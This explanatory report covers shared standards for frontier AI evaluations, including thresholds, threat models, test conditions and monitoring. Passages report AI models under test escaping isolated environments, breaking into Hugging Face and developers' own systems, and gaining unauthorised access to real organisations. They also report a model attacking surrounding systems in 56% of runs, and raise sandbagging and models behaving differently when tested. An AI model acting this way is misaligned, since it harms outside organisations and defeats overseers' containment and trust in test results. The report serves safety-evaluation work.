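# Shared standards for evaluating frontier AI models: what they must specify, how industry develops them, and how they relate to government testing

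## What frontier model evaluations are, and why results are hard to compare

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, answering questions about chemistry, and reading images. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The companies that develop frontier models use evaluations to test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

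Each developer chooses its own tests and test conditions. An evaluation standard would change that by providing an agreed written specification of how to run, score, report or check an evaluation, precise enough that others can tell whether a developer followed it. Few such standards exist so far. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found no widely used standard even for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

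Sources differ on which models count as frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of developers, includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead includes highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The one-year rule is easy to apply, but a dangerous model stops counting once it falls more than a year behind. Defining the frontier by danger keeps that model in, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model could be before the test results are available.

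### The main methods

A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of problems with a fixed way of marking them. Some problems are multiple choice. Others call for longer answers, which a person or a second AI model marks against a written scheme. Question sets are easy to rerun, and their results are easy to put in a table. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can pick the right option by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

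In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps towards a goal inside a sealed-off computer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes using such tasks to test how well models can hack and, in simplified form, whether they can copy themselves from one computer to another.

In expert red teaming, people who know the subject pose as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body in which leading developers agree on safety practices, rates red teaming as good at finding new dangers, which a more systematic test can then measure.

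In the last method, the uplift study, researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only web search, and ask both to carry out steps of a risky procedure, such as part of the protocol for making a pathogen. The difference in performance between the groups is the "uplift", an estimate of how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

A score from one of these methods doesn't convert into a score from another. A model can do very well on written virology questions but give a novice little practical help in the laboratory, and only the trial with people would show this gap.

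### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which differ between companies. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards or to holding the model back. Safeguards are measures that stop people using a model for harm, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring.

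Evaluation starts with threat modelling, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes as the basis for every later step. Developers and outside specialists work out who might misuse a model, for what, and which steps they would need help with. The developer then chooses tests relevant to those steps, runs them, and compares the results with the threshold. A later Frontier Model Forum report (2025) describes a second stage, in which the developer assesses its mitigations, the safeguards and other measures meant to reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows much the same order of identifying a risk, analysing it, and deciding whether it is acceptable. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control.

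Developers do not set thresholds for every capability that worries them. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), kept a separate list of capabilities that might be serious but for which the company could not yet specify a threshold or safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep assessing them.

In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that wants to release a model without the extra safeguards therefore needs convincing evidence that it would not give such help, which is hard to produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower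 bound on the worst the model could do. If testers find nothing harmful, the model may be safe, or they may not have searched well enough.

### Two reports that read the same

In a hypothetical example, two developers each publish a system card, the document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Both cards contain the phrase "no serious biological risk". Both developers used the same 100 problems about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and both had set their threshold at 50 solved.

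| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | on | off |
| Attempts per problem | 1 | 20 |
| Tools | none | web search, biology software |
| Prompts | the bare question | written and refined by experts |
| Problems solved | 8 | 40 |

A's model may look safer because of how it was tested. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of solving any given problem on each try, and its safeguards block one problem in five. With safeguards on and one try per problem, it would solve about 8 of the 100 problems, which is what A reported. Now suppose the safeguards are off and the model gets 20 tries at each problem, which counts as solved if any try succeeds. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries, each with success chance *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 20 that is 0.88, so the model would solve about 88 problems, far over the threshold, even without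 tools or a better prompt.

(Real models are less tidy than this. Some problems stay out of reach however many tries the model gets, so the jump would usually be smaller. It also matters whether the person misusing the model could tell the one good answer from the 19 bad ones. A trained biologist might. A novice often couldn't, and for a novice the figure of 88 overstates the danger.)

Both developers' statements are true. A measured roughly what an ordinary user could get from the product on the day of release, while B measured what someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "safeguard evaluations" and "maximal capability evaluations", and a developer needs both. But the same sentence in a system card can be based on either. A's statement is also more fragile, because it holds only while the safeguards work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus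 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

Real system cards have this problem too. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work on reports that give results only for models with safeguards already applied. They add that a reader often can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the ability, that the testers did too little to elicit it, or that safeguards nobody had stress-tested were suppressing it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that slight changes in a prompt's wording can produce large differences in a score.

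### Four things people call a standard

A and B already share a standard in the loosest sense, because they used the same benchmark. A popular benchmark becomes "the standard" because everyone reports a score on it. It fixes the questions and usually the marking, but not the safeguards, the tools or the number of attempts. Sometimes even the questions vary. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols. McCaslin and colleagues record that OpenAI made the questions open-ended for its o3 model, so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This was probably an improvement, but it means the resulting score can't be compared with anyone else's ProtocolQA score.

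A best-practice guide gives advice on how to do something well but no test of whether anyone has followed it. The Forum's early guide recommends consulting subject experts, varying prompts, and testing the finished product as well as the bare model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of government testing bodies, is more detailed. For example, it recommends keeping 20 to 30% of the test questions aside for the final score, so that evaluators don't refine their prompts on the same questions they use for their reported results. The advice is sound, but a footnote calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so an evaluator could not be in breach of it.

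Engineers usually use "standard" to mean a consensus specification. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a standard as "a formula that describes the best way" of doing something. A standard differs from a guide in meeting two conditions: the people affected have agreed on it, and an outsider can check work against it. STREAM, a proposal by McCaslin and colleagues, meets the second condition. It is a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, and its items include whether the report gives the exact model version, the number of test questions and the safeguards active during the test. Eight researchers wrote it after consulting 23 experts, so it is not a consensus standard in ISO's sense. It also covers only how a test is reported, not how good the test is. The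 Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, aims to meet both conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's job as turning international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check conformity.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is binding on developers, but a binding rule need not be precise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. Two developers could both comply without their results being any easier to compare.

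Material can move from one of these forms to another. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and states that it does not aim to mandate requirements itself.

### What a shared standard is for, and the risk of writing it too early

The obvious purpose of a shared standard is to make results comparable, and the example above shows the problems that arise when they aren't. A standard could also set a minimum level of care. Bengio and colleagues describe how a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. A shared minimum would remove some of that risk, provided that less careful developers were held to it too.

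Developers also have an interest in not repeating work. OpenAI wants assessments to produce evidence that organisations and governments elsewhere could accept without rerunning all the tests, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements across countries. Regulators need evidence they can interpret. Singer and colleagues write that many governments will want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its release. System cards written to different rules give governments little basis for that confidence.

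These purposes don't all call for the same document. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so giving both the same prompts, which seems natural for a comparison, can understate what the second can do. A regulator worried about weapons especially wants to avoid that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

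The usual objection to shared standards is that it is too early to set them. Bengio and colleagues and Singer and colleagues both describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early entrenches weak measures and waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. The same dilemma applies to test methods, and the field's short history gives the objection some support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, putting questions to them as a user would. A standard fixed at that point would have been of little use for testing agents. Test tasks can also become outdated quickly. Models completed fewer than 5% of UK AISI's hour-long software tasks in late 2023, and more than 40% by 2025. Some existing rules use training compute to decide which models need extra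 care, but developers have since found that they can also raise a model's capability by letting it compute for longer when it answers. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, which a standard covering only pre-release tests would miss.

Standardising disclosure before method would partly solve this problem. Requiring developers to report the safeguards, attempts and tools in each test does not commit them to one view of what makes a good test, and it would have revealed the difference between A and B. STREAM takes this approach and is labelled "version 1" because it is expected to be revised. A developer could still meet such a requirement with a poor test, as long as it described the test fully.

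### Who is involved

- Developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build the models, test them and decide whether to release them.
- The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports and announced in 2023, identifies best practices and supports the development of standards.
- Outside evaluators, among them the research organisations METR and SecureBio, test models or check developers' claims; the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own them nor make payment depend on what they find.
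- Government institutes, chiefly CAISI in the US Commerce Department and UK AISI, run their own tests, though UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out.
- Formal standards bodies, above all the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, write consensus standards for AI in general.

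## Which risks to test for, and what result counts as dangerous

Developers A and B in the earlier example had the same threshold, 50 laboratory problems solved out of 100, but nothing explained why 50 should count as dangerous and 49 should not. To justify such a number, a developer has to start from a harm and work towards a test.

### Choosing a risk and writing a threat model

A safety framework should cover only a minority of the things that can go wrong with an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, lists four features of the risks that belong in one. The model adds to the danger already posed by existing tools such as search engines. The harm would be severe and widespread. There is a credible way it could happen, even if it is unlikely. The harm could also happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse,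 for developers to wait and react.

The report finds emerging agreement on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including acting against human intentions or rapidly automating AI research. Each member's framework covered at least two of the three. Members had no common figure for "severe", though the report mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

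The next step is to write a threat model. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum explained how to write one for hacking in its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* report on advanced cyber risks. A developer picks a severe outcome, using past attacks as a guide, and states the attacker's skills and tools. The developer then lists the steps of the attack in order, called a kill chain, and looks for those where the attacker would fail without help.

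Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down a city's water company. The group can write convincing emails and rent servers, but the company keeps its software up to date, and nobody in the group can find a flaw unknown to the software's makers (a "zero-day"). Better emails would save the group a few hours, but a model that finds a zero-day and writes a working exploit for it would get the group into the company's systems. Evaluators should therefore test how well a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The threshold is the point at which a model does this well enough to make the attack realistic for such a group.

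To judge whether a model has reached that point, the Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether it does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-protected target on its own. It advises developers to judge the results together, because one test will rarely be conclusive, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

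In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a similar taxonomy for biology evaluations. It sorts tests into four kinds: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate laboratory or weapons work. It divides hazardous knowledge by stage of an attack, from the first idea through acquiring materials and building the weapon to releasing it and amplifying its effects. A developer can use the taxonomy to find gaps in its tests, such as having 1,000 questions on textbook biology but none on the stage where its imagined attacker would get stuck. But the taxonomy sets no threshold score for any category, and the Forum left matching threat models to categories as its next step.

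The general taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations, published the same day, mainly set out terminology, including the distinction between maximal capability and safeguard evaluations. It also narrowed what "maximal" means. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to assume a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to train it much further, rather than one with unlimited resources. The taxonomy left the depth and frequency of testing to later guidance.

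### Three developers, one kind of attack

The June 2025 report describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. The first, which it calls an enabling capability threshold, is an ordinary capability threshold. The second, an acceptable deployment threshold, marks whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to deploy the model. By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also saw its members converging on what the first threshold should cover for cyber attacks. In their frameworks, members typically asked whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it could carry out a whole attack by itself.

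The companies' thresholds differ more than this suggests. The table paraphrases OpenAI's thresholds from its *Path to Astra* (2026) and the Forum's cyber report, Anthropic's from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's from what the Forum quoted in February 2026.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Safeguards before release |
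| OpenAI, "Critical" | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy; a separate compliance framework has capability tiers | No duty under the policy from hacking ability alone |
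| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Further safeguards, which may depend on other developers adopting similar ones |

The duties in OpenAI's rows come from its *Preparedness Framework*. Google's condition about other developers comes from the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 account of Google's framework. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says it published to meet California's SB 53. OpenAI also has a second document for legal purposes and notes that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. So before comparing two companies, a reader has to check which document each threshold comes from.

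Suppose testers at all three companies find that a new model, working alone, can write exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems. At OpenAI, this finding alone would require safeguards during the rest of the model's training. Google DeepMind would still have to estimate the expected harm, and could argue that defenders would use the same model to fix the flaws first. Anthropic's main policy would not require any action in response to the finding, though its compliance framework might.

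OpenAI faced nearly this situation with Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

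That is strong evidence, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and no passing score defines which test results would meet it. OpenAI's staff had to judge that the results were enough, and another company might have waited for more. The threshold may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

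A developer can also act without a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's policy allows it to be more careful than the policy requires, but an outsider reading its thresholds could not have predicted the delay and can't tell what finding would cause another.

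### When to run the tests

The simplest deadline for a test is the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum places maximal capability tests after developers have trained the model to follow instructions and before they add safeguards, because the model is usually most capable then. Safeguard tests follow. The Forum's cyber report adds another round of tests as close to release as possible, to catch any capabilities the model gained in late training.

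Updates after release also call for new tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, trains the model further, gives it a new tool, or builds it into a larger system. It doesn't say how large a change has to be. In October 2024 Anthropic decided to run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The interval had been three months, which Anthropic found made teams test often at the expense of testing well. Its current policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Developers can screen a new model with less work through a relative capability assessment, which compares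 it with one they have already tested.

If the threat model is a malicious customer, testing before release is early enough, because customers can't use the model until it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that did not fit this threat model. It had been testing models for hacking ability, with safeguards reduced to show everything they could do. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised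 access to a real organisation's systems.

These incidents made internal use a central issue in 2026. A maximal capability evaluation needs a powerful model with its safeguards off, so a standard that requires this test must also specify how to contain the model. Developers were also using unreleased models internally. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

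OpenAI responded by moving its checks into training. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

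Anthropic's rule starts later, once the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has publicly analysed. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days. The company could use the model for weeks before outsiders read anything about it, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. OpenAI's Critical threshold creates a duty to protect a model during development, which helps only if someone tests the model early enough in development to notice that it has crossed the threshold.

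### Putting a number on "substantial help"

Several of the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected are defined as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum admits that this wording leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes it harder to compare them. Replacing these adjectives with numbers is difficult, even with good data from an uplift study.

Suppose an attack has five steps, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, and a model raises that to 70%. The help on each step looks moderate, but the novice has to complete all five. If the steps are independent, the chance of success rises from 0.5⁵, about 3%, to 0.7⁵, about 17%, which is more than five times as high. If the fifth step instead has a 1% chance of success and the model doesn't help with it, the overall chance still nearly quadruples, but only from 0.06% to 0.24%. A threshold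 of "20 percentage points on any step" would flag both cases, and so would a threshold of "three times more likely overall". Neither threshold accounts for how many people might attempt the attack, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question.

The developer must also decide what to compare the model with. IT Brief New Zealand reported an example from Anthropic's draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). Anthropic reasoned that a model able to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have helped attackers a great deal before the flaw was disclosed, but that finding it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners can find it too.

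If each new model is compared only with what is already available, it may look harmless. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points of added success, and each model in a series adds 4 points to the one before. No model crosses the limit when compared with its predecessor, but the third crosses it, at 12 points, when measured from a fixed starting point. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". According to its 2025 report, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with existing tools, while Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. However, a fixed baseline may lead a careful developer to withhold something that anyone can get elsewhere. Two companies could use the same threshold and still reach opposite conclusions because their baselines differ.

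### Common thresholds, or each developer's own

The best argument for common thresholds is that a company finds it hard to keep a threshold that binds it alone, as Anthropic's experience shows. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether each developer's safety case was adequate.

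Shared thresholds can also spread a mistake to every developer that adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and generally neglect the well-resourced groups that could do the most damage. Microsoft's highest threshold is an exception because it covers expert, well-funded attackers. That exception might have been lost if the Forum's members had all adopted the consensus.

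Specific numbers in a standard can also go out of date. Anthropic's early policy fixed details such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, but the company dropped them in 2024 because new research could make such methods outdated. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, but only xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that the other seven were right not to, because a threshold written as a score on that test could not have distinguished Astra from any stronger model.

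This favours sharing the threat scenario, the baseline and what developers must do after a dangerous result, while leaving them to choose the tests. One of Meta's thresholds comes close to the right level of detail. A model meets it if it can break into a company-sized network that follows good security practice, from start to finish and without human help. Two developers could build different test networks and still test for the same capability.

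Loss of control is harder to treat this way, because developers have not settled on the scenario to test for. The Frontier Model Forum calls these risks entirely novel, with no established way to assess them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as research areas for which the company was still developing threat models. Tests for loss of control often have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised it was being tested could have produced the same result.

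One of Anthropic's risk thresholds depends on how people use the model. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The same model could meet these conditions at one company but not at another that gives it less access, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it crosses the threshold.

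One way to cross another of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a year at double speed would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold. Progress may also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more chips, so someone still has to decide how much of the doubling is due to AI. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that a model has not crossed it if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress holds steady because other sources of progress are slowing.

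## Fixing the conditions of a test

A threshold such as "can break into a well-protected company network without human help" does not specify how long the model may run, which tools it gets, or how hard testers try to bring out its full ability. Changing these conditions can affect a score more than replacing the model with its successor.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. A test setup, or harness, is the software, tools, instructions and computing budget that a model gets during a test. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes both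 scores from ARC Prize.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. With the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The newer model scored less than 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup, while switching to the adapted setup raised the newer model's score by about 30 points and GPT-6 Astra's by about 37.

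OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official setup. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched to the settings it uses in its own products, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output.

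According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a plain setup to make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. OpenAI would rather compare models under the settings that customers use. Both aims are reasonable, but they require different tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% measures how it does with a basic setup that any model could use, not the most it can do. Its 100% measures what it can do when it keeps its reasoning, but that score isn't a fair basis for ranking it against models that were never given a setup of their own. The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, which is above GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score and below its higher one.

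The puzzle-game episode matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI investigated because Sol's score looked suspiciously low. On a test of weapons knowledge, a developer has much less reason to check whether some setting is lowering its model's score, because a low score is good news for the developer.

### Ten conditions to match

Two testers can compare their results only if they match, or at least disclose, nine conditions besides the setup: the model version, safeguards, tools, computing budget, number of attempts, elicitation effort, human baseline, leaked questions, and isolation of the test environment.

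One product name can cover several versions of a model. ARC Prize later explained that the preview of OpenAI's o3 it had tested differed from the o3 that customers got. The preview handled only text and could use more computing power when answering, so its scores didn't describe the product. Versions can also improve between tests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones*, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the gain. Developers often have to start testing before the final version exists. The Frontier Model Forum describes efforts to test a snapshot close to the final version and then check automatically that later changes stay within bounds, but says these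 techniques are not yet reliable.

"Safeguards off" also needs a definition, because a tester can disable the filters around a model and still face the refusals that the developer trained into it. TechInformed reported that when government agencies compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with closed American ones, they disabled "system-level safeguards" on the American models. That phrase may not cover trained refusals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a "low-refusal" version for assessments, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. It reasons that even attackers with few resources can get past ordinary refusals through jailbreaks or basic retraining.

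The Forum warns that the same model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. It suggests leaving a margin for this, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

A larger computing budget usually raises the score. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the same series, the o3 preview scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. A standard has to name the reasoning effort setting as well as the limit on money, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or time, because a higher setting can cost less. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and cost $48,090 to run. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, because it finished the games in fewer moves. A $30,000 cap would have excluded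 only the medium-effort run.

As the example of developers A and B showed, extra attempts can greatly raise the score of a model that succeeds only sometimes. They should count if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, because one success is enough. But if the target locks out intruders after one failure, the right figure is the success rate on a single try.

Elicitation effort is harder to standardize because it depends partly on skill. Two teams with the same tools and budget may write prompts of very different quality. The Frontier Model Forum asks testers to assume a particular attacker and to separate failures that a better prompt would correct from real limits of the model. This advice is sensible, but two honest teams could still stop improving their prompts at different points.

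A human baseline lets evaluators make claims such as "better than an expert", but whether a claim holds can depend on which people are tested. ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. But the score also depends on how efficiently a player solves them, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get about 48%. A model scoring 60% would therefore beat the average tester but not the best human performance. For risk tests, the Forum lists what to settle about the people in the comparison: their expertise, time, pay or other incentives, and access to outside resources. For example, a virologist is much harder to beat when given a week and a library instead of an hour and no reference books.

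Leaked questions raise scores because a model can recall answers from its training data. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Leakage probably explains part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. A standard could require developers to report the date of the questions, the date the training data ends, and any search for test questions in that data. Developers also need to disclose deliberate practice for a test, which is separate from leakage. For example, ARC Prize notes that the o3 preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

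Isolating a model during a test protects outsiders, but it can also lower the model's score. The AI Security Institute used to give models open internet access in hacking tests, to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that in one such test, models took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs tests, and the institute resumed most of its work.

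*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends containing models in tests like these with limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. But a model cut off from the internet can't download the manuals and software an attacker could, so its score may understate the danger. Testers can put local copies of such material inside the isolated network, and they should list what they included.

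### What the Forum's report covers

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's members handle many of these conditions and sorts assessments into three types.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that has already been tested. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology than a model the developer already considers safe to release, the developer can stop there. It can also stop if the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards. The Forum trusts this comparison less as a model gets closer to a dangerous level, because a small gain on a benchmark may then reflect an important gain in ability.

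The comparison also fails if the two models had different setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort with the standard setup, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings. Someone comparing those scores would conclude that OpenAI had made no progress between the two models. The models also played different sets of games, so their scores wouldn't be strictly comparable even with the same setup.

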